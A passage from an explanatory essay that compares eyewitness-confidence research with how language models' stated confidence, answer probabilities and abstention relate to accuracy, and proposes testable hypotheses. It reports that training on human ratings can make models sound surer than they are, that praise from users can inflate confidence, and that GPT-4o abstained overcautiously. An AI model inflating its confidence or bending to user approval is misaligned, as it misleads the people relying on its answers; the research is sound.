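| Identifications of culprits made with high confidence | 242 of 618 (39%) | 375 of 623 (60%) |
| Identifications of innocent suspects made with high confidence | 35 of 197 (18%) | 109 of 220 (50%) |
| Accuracy of high-confidence suspect identifications | 87% | 77% |
| Accuracy of low-confidence suspect identifications | 69% | 69% |

Confident identifications of innocent suspects were about three times as common after praise as after doubt, while confident identifications of culprits were about one and a half times as common. Confidence was therefore worse at distinguishing correct suspect identifications from mistaken ones after praise (AUROC about 0.55) than after doubt (about 0.61).

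The last row of the table supports the claim that unsure witnesses were equally likely to be wrong whatever feedback they had received. Doubt lowered confidence in many correct identifications, but it did the same to mistaken ones in about the same proportion, and accuracy at low confidence did not change. Praise still did harm, because it left fewer mistaken witnesses unsure. Only 11% of identifications of innocent suspects had low confidence after praise, compared with 33% after doubt.

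Bell and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate choices based on real recognition from guesses. When participants recognized the culprit, high confidence was 72% as likely after doubt as after praise. When they guessed someone from the lineup, it was only 24% as likely. People seem to rely more on what others tell them when they don't have a clear memory. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of praise from the effect of doubt. Its threshold for high confidence was also lower than the 90% that many lineup studies use, so the 87% is hard to compare with their 97%.

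### What the exoneration records can prove

The law professor Brandon Garrett examined the cases of the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests had cleared after conviction. Eyewitnesses had misidentified 190 of them, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of those cases. Almost all the witnesses had been certain at trial. If nearly all of them had been unsure at first, considering their initial confidence might have prevented most of these convictions.

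Garrett found early problems in 57% of the 161 cases with trial records (92 cases in one account, 91 in a later one). In his description, quoted by The American Prospect, witnesses in these trials "had earlier been uncertain", and had picked fillers or other suspects, picked no one, or described being unsure. Wixted told a jury in 2019 that a record of the first test existed in 91 cases and that the witness had lacked confidence in every one, which would mean that all the available evidence shows early doubt. But by Garrett's description, 91 is the number of cases with a known early problem, not the number in which a record of the first test survived.

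Berkowitz and colleagues, including Garrett, break the figure down. In 64 cases the witness first picked a filler, another suspect or no one. In 15 the witness claimed never to have seen the attacker's face. In only 34 cases, or 21%, did witnesses testify that they had been uncertain when they first identified the defendant. Some cases belong to more than one group, so the numbers add up to more than 91. The records therefore don't support Wixted and Wells's statement that witnesses first identified most of these defendants with low confidence, unless "low confidence" also covers witnesses who did not pick the defendant at all.

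The remaining 70 cases may include more hesitant first identifications, which could put the true number well above 34, but nobody can say by how much. Lawyers did not always ask about first confidence, and the police rarely wrote it down in the 1980s and 1990s. Witnesses who did answer relied on memory, and the feedback experiments suggest that many would have forgotten their doubts, as Thompson did.

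The records also contain only mistakes, so they can suggest how often mistaken witnesses had shown doubt. Working out how often doubtful witnesses were mistaken would also require a count of correct identifications, and the experiments and police studies are better evidence for that. The exonerations also can't show how often a witness was sure at the first lineup and still wrong. Wixted has called such errors rare, but Berkowitz and colleagues answer that nobody has the data to know. The police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

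## What pristine and contaminated confidence would mean for a language model

Research on witnesses suggests testing a language model by recording its confidence when it first answers, before anyone reacts, and then checking how later messages affect that confidence. This is an analogy, and findings about human memory are not evidence of how a language model behaves.

Several papers have made related comparisons, but they deal with contradiction, suggestion and the source of a memory rather than the conditions for a proper first test. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrow cross-examination from the courts by having one model question another about a claim and look for contradictions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, trace some overconfidence to what they call suggestibility and compare it with suggestibility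 in people. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapt a test of human memory. The model reads word pairs and completes others itself, then has to identify which words it produced and state its confidence, with or without corrections along the way. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) has a chatbot interview human witnesses.

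Those conditions carry over fairly easily because they are rules for good experiments. Wixted and Wells describe a 1990 comparison by Wells and Luus in which the officer is the experimenter, the witness is the subject, and the police have a hypothesis about who is guilty. A researcher who questions a model is in much the same position as the officer.

### Four conditions for a first test

A model's confidence is pristine if the model reports it at the first test, at once, under neutral questioning and before any feedback.

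The first test is the first time the question comes up in a conversation. A fresh conversation contains no earlier answer for the model to repeat or defend. But some chat services save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, and companies often add instructions the user cannot see. Either could affect the answer, so a tester should switch them off or at least record them.

A neutral question does not hint at the answer. "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" is neutral, while "I'm fairly sure it was Upton Sinclair, can you confirm?" is not. The second question is like an investigator telling a witness "We got the guy" before the lineup, an example from Wixted and Wells. The question should also allow "I don't know" as an answer, just as the police should warn a witness that the offender may not be in the lineup.

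Hints are hard to avoid when the tester asks how likely a particular answer is to be right, because the question has to mention the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin imagine a model that knows nothing about a man called Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They propose to ask about several alternatives and divide by the total:

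adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in the answer and its alternatives

If the total is below 1, they keep the original figure. With these two years, the total is 1.2 and the adjusted confidence is 50%. If the model also gave 60% to each of eight other years, the total would be 6 and the adjusted confidence 10%. Like the fillers in a lineup, the alternatives show whether the model would have accepted almost anything. Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that a model may have some reason to raise its confidence in a claim a user mentions, since the mention could be evidence.

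Two requests for confidence that mean the same thing are still different inputs to a model, and may produce different numbers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* checks for this by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the wording of the request. If the numbers vary a lot between equivalent wordings, none of them should be called the model's pristine confidence.

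Keeping the questioner from reacting is easier with a model than with a witness. A program can send the same words whatever the model answers, and it has no face or tone of voice to reveal a reaction.

The requirement that confidence be reported immediately is harder to apply to a language model. A witness's memory changes over days, but a model does not change between messages unless its developers update it, so the text between the answer and the confidence report matters more than the time. If the model first writes three paragraphs defending its answer, those paragraphs become part of the input and may raise its confidence. Wixted and Wells describe a similar effect in witnesses, who become more confident when they prepare for cross-examination, perhaps because rehearsal makes the memory more vivid.

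Confidence can also be measured too early. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* recommends recording a witness's confidence at the identification, because a prediction made beforehand is a weak guide to accuracy. A model can similarly be asked for its confidence before, with or after its answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) proposes asking for it separately from the answer, so the best order for people may not be the best for models.

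### When an influence contaminates confidence

An influence contaminates a model's confidence if it changes that confidence without a matching change in the chance that the answer is right. (Researchers also use "contamination" for a different problem, test questions leaking into training data.) Any one answer is either right or wrong, so the chance has to be measured across a group of similar cases. If an influence raises a model's average confidence from 70% to 90%, but the share of right answers rises only from 70% to 72%, then 18 of the 20 points of added confidence are not matched by added accuracy.

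Consider a user who replies "Great answer!" If this user praises everything, the praise carries no information, and any rise in confidence is contamination. But a user who knows the subject may praise right answers more often than wrong ones. Let p be the chance that the answer was right before the praise, r the share of right answers that the user praises, and w the share of wrong ones. Then

chance of being right after praise = pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

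With p at 70%, r at 90% and w at 30%, the chance rises to 88%, and the model's confidence should rise with it. If r and w are equal, the chance stays at 70%. Whether the same two words contaminate the model's confidence or properly inform it can therefore depend on the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) use this kind of calculation to work out how much advice of a stated accuracy should change a model's confidence.

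A true document from the user usually doesn't contaminate the model's confidence. If the user pastes in a reliable article on the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature, the model's confidence in "Sinclair Lewis" should rise, but so should its chance of giving that answer. However, an accurate biography of Upton Sinclair that never mentions the prize might make the model more confident in "Upton Sinclair", which is wrong.

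Training that rewards sounding sure is a clearer case of contamination. Many developers train models on human ratings, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) suggests that raters often favour confident answers even when these are no more accurate. If raters prefer "It was Sinclair Lewis" to "I think it was Sinclair Lewis, but I'm not certain", and equally prefer "It was Upton Sinclair" to a hesitant version, the training raises stated confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The same ratings may also make the model more accurate, in which case only the excess confidence is contamination.

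Training that rewards accurate probabilities is harder to classify. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Developers retrain it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The model then gives the same answers but states 90% confidence in half of them and 50% in the other half, and each figure matches the share of those answers that are right. Average confidence has fallen by 25 points with no change in accuracy, so by the definition the training has contaminated the model's confidence. Yet the confidence is now better, and its AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 0.74.

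One could count only influences that make confidence worse as contamination, but then the same influence could count or not depending on how hard the questions are. Suppose the original model is 95% confident in every answer but right only 70% of the time. If a user says "I doubt it" after every answer and the model's confidence falls to 70%, its calibration becomes perfect, but only by luck. On easier questions, where the model was right 95% of the time, the same doubt would have made its calibration worse. In both cases, the model is equally confident in every answer, so its confidence still can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

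It is simpler to treat being untouched and being accurate as different properties. Whether confidence is untouched depends on its history, while its accuracy depends on how it compares with outcomes. The imaginary model's original confidence was untouched by the new training but useless for finding errors.

### Contamination by conversation and by training

A user's praise, doubt or misleading question becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words, but it does not change the model itself. If the user starts a new conversation with no saved notes from the old one, what the user said earlier has no effect on the model's answers.

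Training changes the numbers inside the model that produce every answer, so its effects persist in a fresh conversation. A model that has learned to sound sure will do so from its first reply. The four conditions for a first test guard against contamination by conversation but not by training, so a model's first confidence can be pristine by the standards of a police lineup and still be badly inflated.

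Falsehoods in the training text can have a similar effect. If the false claim that Upton Sinclair won the prize appears on many web pages, the model may become more confident in that answer, even though it is no more likely to be right. The model is then like the shop clerk who sees an arrested man's photograph in a newspaper before the lineup.

The two kinds of contamination require different experiments. A researcher can measure the effect of a message by asking the same model the same question with and without it. Measuring the effect of training requires versions of the model from before and after that training, which outsiders often cannot get. Training can also affect how strongly a model reacts to users. If raters reward agreement, for example, the model may learn to become more confident whenever a user praises it. Starting a new conversation would remove the effect of earlier praise,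 but the model would still be susceptible to new praise.

### Where the comparison with witnesses fails

The police can test a witness for the first time only once. A model can take the same test again with no memory of the previous one, which is impossible with people, as Kumaran and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 paper. A researcher who forgot to record a model's first confidence can therefore recover it, as long as the same version and settings are still available. Repeated tests also allow a better experiment. Researchers who study how feedback affects witnesses have to compare different groups of people, but a single model can be tested on the same question after receiving praise, doubt or no feedback.

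A person who looks at the same picture twice forms a slightly different impression each time, but repeating a test exactly on a language model may reveal nothing new. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* that the models they study give identical probabilities for identical inputs. They create variation by changing irrelevant details of a picture, such as the positions of its elements, while keeping the evidence for each answer the same. Written answers can still differ between runs if the software draws words at random, so agreement between sampled answers reflects those draws rather than fresh impressions.

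Researchers can read a model's answer probabilities as well as its stated confidence, so they can check whether praise changed one or both. A jury can hear a witness say "I'm sure" and may learn how quickly the witness chose, but it cannot measure the strength of the memory directly. A model therefore has no single "first confidence", and researchers need to test each signal separately.

Models learned to write "I'm absolutely certain" from text by people, who had their own reasons for being certain or pretending to be, so the phrase may reflect the style of a conversation more than the model's chance of being right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* suggests one way to check: tell a model to answer as a person of a particular race, gender or age. If its stated confidence changes but its accuracy does not, the assigned character has contaminated the confidence.

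People may also judge their confidence partly by how remembering feels, for example by how easily a name comes to mind. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, presume that models lack such cues because they have no feelings, though they may still use features of the task, such as its difficulty. If models used only those features, their stated confidence would track how hard a question looks and would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right. But numbers inside a model might provide the same information as those feelings even if the model feels nothing, so experiments are needed to test whether models have such cues.

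A more basic objection is that a model is not a witness at all. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people value one another's words for the thinking behind them, and that model-generated text, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it. This is a good reason not to believe a model merely because it sounds like a sincere person. But the model's confidence could still be related to whether it is right, just as a barometer's readings help people predict rain even though it has no thoughts about the weather.

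### Five hypotheses and what would refute them

The analogy leads to five hypotheses. AUROC depends partly on accuracy, so researchers testing these hypotheses should compare different signals on the same answers, and compare different versions of a model on questions where the versions are about equally accurate.

1. **Confidence read at the first answer in a fresh conversation separates right answers from wrong ones.** An AUROC close to 0.5 on varied questions, with enough errors to rule out bad luck, would refute this for the signal in question. The bar is low, since a signal with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass and still be of little use.

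2. **Later reactions move confidence more than accuracy.** To test this, a researcher can assign praise, doubt or a neutral remark at random after each answer. The hypothesis fails if confidence stays put, or if it moves only as much as the share of right answers does. Doubt may make the model switch answers, so the researcher should record its confidence in both the original answer and the final one. If doubt made a model abandon many correct answers, and its confidence in its final answers fell by the same amount as its accuracy, the doubt would have done harm without supporting the hypothesis.

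3. **Rewards for correctness alone or for sounding sure weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, and rewards for accurate probabilities restore it.** A reward for correctness alone gives a right answer the same score whether the model states 55% or 99%, so it does nothing to keep stated confidence accurate. The first half of the hypothesis fails if confidence ranks answers as well after such training as before. The second half fails if rewards for accurate probabilities leave the ranking no better. An improvement in calibration alone would not be enough, because simply lowering every number can produce one.

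4. **Low confidence is a safer sign of error than high confidence is of truth.** "Safer" here means that the signal survives bad conditions, as a witness's initial doubt does when the lineup is unfair. Imagine a model that is right 70% of the time, with 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones below some cut-off. Users then praise everything, and the shares below the cut-off fall to 20% and 3%. The accuracy of high-confidence answers drops from 84% to 74%, while the share of low-confidence answers that are wrong barely moves, from 72% to 74%. The hypothesis fails if low confidence loses as much of its value as high confidence does. Tests should include influences that lower confidence, such as doubt from users or rewards for caution, because these could push many right answers below the cut-off.

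5. **Signals less exposed to reward, such as answer probability, keep more information than stated confidence.** The test is to measure each signal before and after post-training. If answer probability loses as much of its ability to rank answers as stated confidence does, the hypothesis is wrong. Exposure is a matter of degree, however. Raters see the words "I'm certain" and never see the probabilities, but reinforcement learning changes the probabilities too. A readout of internal activity may be less exposed than either, unless developers use that readout as part of the reward.

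## Why answer probabilities can reveal errors, and when they cannot

The training that teaches a model to predict text gives some reason to expect lower probabilities for its wrong answers than for its right ones. The argument needs three premises:

1. Training makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.
2. The answers that appear most often in that text tend to be true.
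3. The question resembles the text the model learned from.

Experiments support the first premise fairly well for base models that answer directly. The second and third premises fail on some kinds of questions, and a model can then be wrong with high confidence.

### How predicting text leads to calibration

The logarithmic penalty used in training is a proper scoring rule, so a model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. If "Lewis" follows a certain phrase in 70% of texts and another name follows it in the other 30%, giving "Lewis" a probability of 0.7 results in an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9.

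No model matches every frequency in its data, but calibration requires much less than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model produces such texts 60% of the time, although they make up only 50% of real text. Now multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. At s = 1,

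rate of change of the average penalty = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

so a factor slightly below 1 would lower the penalty. If training has already found every improvement as simple as this one, the two shares must be nearly equal. The model may still know very little, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also pass this test.

Calibration alone therefore doesn't reveal errors. But if a calibrated model's confidence varies between answers, the more confident answers must be right more often, so its AUROC must be above 0.5.

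*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options and the model only had to pick a letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each option was right. This match, called calibration, generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few examples. Listing the options helped because it fixed the wording, so the probability of a correct answer was not split among different phrasings.

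When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Its probabilities were good for comparing the other options but worse for showing that all of them were wrong.

The same researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training only on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85. The predictions were much better on the kinds of question used in training, which is consistent with the third premise.

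### From words to meanings

The training penalty applies to words, while a user wants to know whether the meaning is right. Most questions raise this problem, but questions with lettered options avoid it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word but wrote mostly gibberish.

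Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of how a model calibrated on words can also become calibrated on meanings. They ask a model the same question 50 times, group the answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This is sampling agreement, with enough samples to estimate the total probability of each meaning. If the model is calibrated, then across the questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group is right 70% of the time.

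Suppose instead that it is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower the probability of every wording of its favourite answer, so that their total falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Its average penalty would fall by about 0.02, because

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696, and −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its penalty. They assume that ordinary training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, and support this assumption with weaker theoretical results.

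The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The model needs this prediction because it writes one token at a time, so to make "Sinclair Lewis" less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of its first words.

The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident, which fits the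 theory because rewards replace the original penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly by training small add-ons to predict, without any working, a base model's answers to school mathematics problems. The base model was well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it did badly, which was mostly when the base model reasoned before answering. This makes the explanation more convincing than the calibration results alone do, although the experiment covered one family of models and one set of problems.

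### When the model reasons first

Reasoning before answering breaks the condition, because a model that can work out an answer step by step often can't predict the result in advance. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics problems. On school problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many attempts gave a different one. Low agreement among attempts was therefore a poor reason to reject the most common answer.

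Reasoning can also make a model's errors harder to spot. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the comparison involved no change in training. The models answered 1,171 problems eight times each. Althoubi then measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two of them match is

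C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For instance, if four of six wrong answers name Upton Sinclair and the other two each name a different person, C is 12/30, or 0.40.

When the models used reasoning, their wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate of matching wrong answers rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they got fewer problems wrong, and those problems may have been of a different kind. But the difference remained when Althoubi counted only problems that produced several errors both with and without reasoning.

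In the smaller model, a higher answer probability predicted a right answer when the model did not reason first, but a wrong answer when it did. This is possibly because the model has already stated its conclusion in its reasoning, so the probability measures how likely it is to repeat that conclusion. Anyone using answer probabilities to find a reasoning model's errors should first check, on questions with known answers, whether a high probability predicts right or wrong answers.

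### Does the gap between two answers behave like evidence?

Calibration is a property of many answers, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities reflect noisy evidence about each question, as human confidence does in the simple account. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using the gap between the scores of two possible answers.

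A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If Sinclair Lewis has a probability of 0.72 and Upton Sinclair 0.18, the gap is ln 4, or 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.44, the gap is only 0.04. A gap that acts like evidence should have four properties:

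1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The gap moves steadily towards the answer that the evidence favours.
3. Among questions of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap grows on right answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

The first two would also hold for a crude score that only rose and fell with the evidence. The last two are stricter because they concern differences between equally hard questions. The fourth is the same pattern of rising and falling confidence that the simple account predicts for people.

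Kumaran and colleagues began with pictures so that they could control the strength of the evidence. In one task, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged which of two patches had higher contrast. The contrast difference predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.864. The score gap was a better predictor, at 0.907, and combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.926. The score gap also predicted correctness among pictures with similar contrast differences. As the contrast difference grew, the score gap rose on right answers, with a slope of +8.08, and fell on wrong ones, with a slope of −1.11.

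The same pattern appeared when the model judged sizes and shapes, and it appeared in three other models, one of which reasons before answering. The only exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the gap on wrong answers stayed flat instead of falling.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a test of memory, which is more relevant to factual questions. They asked the Qwen model which of two cities had the larger population, using 50,000 pairs drawn from 5,000 cities. It was right only 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, among pairs with similar population ratios, a larger gap predicted a right answer (odds ratio 1.36, where 1 would mean no relation). The gap also rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones.

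The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. Two models had to compare the numbers of objects in blurred scenes, or say whether a certain object was present. The gap still helped to predict correctness after controlling for blur, and it still grew on right answers as the pictures became clearer. On wrong answers, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four tests and grew slightly in the fourth, instead of shrinking.

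Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what the evidence inside the model should look like. That is reasonable, but it means the strictest prediction can be tested only on simple tasks. The third property matters more for finding errors, and it still held in the complex scenes.

### Do models act on their confidence?

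A signal can predict errors without affecting what the model does. In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues let the Qwen model withdraw its answer and told it to do so unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withdrew 87.7% of its answers. It kept its safest ones, of which 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% overall. But 91.2% of the answers it withdrew were also right, so it largely ignored the 60% threshold.

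*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence causally affects its decision to answer or abstain. The researchers turned difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded its probability. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, abstaining, to the same questions. This option could not have influenced the recorded probabilities because they were measured before it was available.

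GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of 1,000 questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as question difficulty or any other factor in the analysis. The model became gradually more likely to answer as its confidence rose, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

But confidence left much of GPT-4o's choice of which questions to answer unexplained. The model was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer all of them and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer, a small gain for skipping more than half. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence. If that figure holds for these questions, answering only the 43% with the highest confidence would have made at least 81% of its answers right, which suggests that its choices used much less information than its probabilities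 contained.

The third phase tested causation by changing numbers inside Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internals are open to researchers:

1. The researchers chose 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence.
2. They averaged the model's internal activity for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one.
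3. While the model worked on 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this difference to its activity, or subtracted it.

Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a statistical analysis, a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in the rule that connects confidence with abstention accounted for 26.2%.

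The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it is less certain that it changed only the model's confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the intervention may also have pushed the model directly towards answering or abstaining. The 67.1% figure has a similar weakness, because the shift in confidence includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

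In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they would answer. GPT-4o was again too cautious, abstaining half the time on questions where its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%.

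A signal can guide behaviour without being accurate. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 but still predicted when the model abstained. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at identifying right answers. So if a model abstains when its confidence is low, that is weak evidence that the answers it withholds are wrong.

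### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

The second premise connects the training text with the truth. Suppose that, on each of ten questions, the text gives one answer 80% of the time. A model that matches the text will give each of these answers a probability of 0.8. Its confidence will also be calibrated against the truth if about eight of the ten answers are correct. If most of them are wrong, the model will be confident and wrong on most of the questions, even though it matches the text perfectly.

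Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their theory need not hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options. Listing the true answer next to the popular mistake may help, but users rarely provide such a list.

Text also reflects what people find believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked older models whether arguments were logically valid. One argument was that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students must write essays. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, so the probability of the answer "valid"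 partly measured believability.

Asking again doesn't expose a confident mistake if the model gives the same answer every time, as it did in Meyer and colleagues' examples of the boxer and the ambulance. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors in four models, using trivia and science questions. It counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers, measured by AUROC averaged over the four models and two datasets.

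| Signal | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Among the signals that don't need answers marked right or wrong, it was the best at detecting errors that were not repeated, but it did slightly worse than chance on repeated errors. This was almost inevitable, because the samples for a repeated error all agree by definition, and the samples for a right answer can't agree more than that. The answer probability also lost most of its value on repeated errors. The performance of the probes, which the researchers had trained on the other dataset, fell less.

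Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as size increased, while other errors became much rarer. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of a model's mistakes as it improves, and checking whether its answers agree with each other may reveal a smaller share of them.

Tan and colleagues leave open what causes repeated errors, but one of their results counts against blaming them all on misconceptions in the training text. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. If most such errors came from popular falsehoods on the web, models trained on similar text should share more of them. The result doesn't rule out misconceptions, because the larger Llama model may have learned some of the material better, but it suggests that many confident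 errors are specific to one model. That also explains why a second model can help find them.

Models make some confident errors even though they have learned the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes many such cases in Llama and Gemma models. *HACK* (2025) argues that researchers should separate these from confident errors caused by missing knowledge. Correcting the training text might supply a missing fact, but it would not be enough when the model has already learned the fact and still gives another answer.

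### Questions unlike the training text

The third premise fails when a question is unlike anything in the model's training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" They suggest that this question may be rare in the training text and may lead some models to answer incorrectly.

Questions with a false premise are harder still. Kalai and Vempala use the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which has no true continuation. A model trained on text will tend to supply names, because people who begin such a sentence rarely end it by saying they have no idea. Similarly, Upton Sinclair never won the Nobel Prize for Literature, but a model asked in which year he won it might still give 1930 a high probability, because 1930 fits the question better than any other year.

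In such a case, the answer probability compares one wrong answer with other wrong answers. It can show which year best fits the premise, but a high value doesn't show that the premise is true. The difficulty Kadavath and colleagues found with "none of the above" suggests the same weakness. It might be better to ask the model first whether the event happened, since its probabilities for "yes" and "no" would then concern the premise itself.

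### Why a calibrated model must still produce falsehoods

Even if the training text contained only true statements, a calibrated base model would still make some false ones. Kalai and Vempala prove this for what they call arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where. No rule lets a model work out such a fact if it isn't in the training text.

The proof uses the Good-Turing estimate from statistics. If half the lunch reports in a large collection describe a lunch that appears only once, about half of all future reports will describe a lunch that isn't in the collection. About half of a calibrated model's reports must also describe new lunches. But the model has no information that distinguishes the new lunches that happened from those that didn't, and far more false reports are possible than true ones, so nearly all its new reports will be false.

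With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false statements satisfies

share false ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300F / H − 7 / √n

Here F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model learns from a million documents, half the facts in them appear only once, and there is one true fact for every million possible falsehoods. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so at least 49% of the model's statements of this kind will be false.

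The original theorem assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

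The theorem limits how often a calibrated model is right, but it doesn't imply that the model will be confident when it is wrong. A model with no information about someone's birthday should spread its probability over the whole year, giving each wrong date less than 1%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Comparing the answers could have revealed that the model was guessing. Errors about obscure facts should therefore be easier to catch than a popular falsehood, which the model may repeat every time.

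The theorem also gives no statistical reason for a model to make errors about books and articles that the training text mentions several times, or in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer. It applies only to models whose statements match the frequencies in text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". This system could avoid false answers altogether, but it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text.

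## What stated confidence measures

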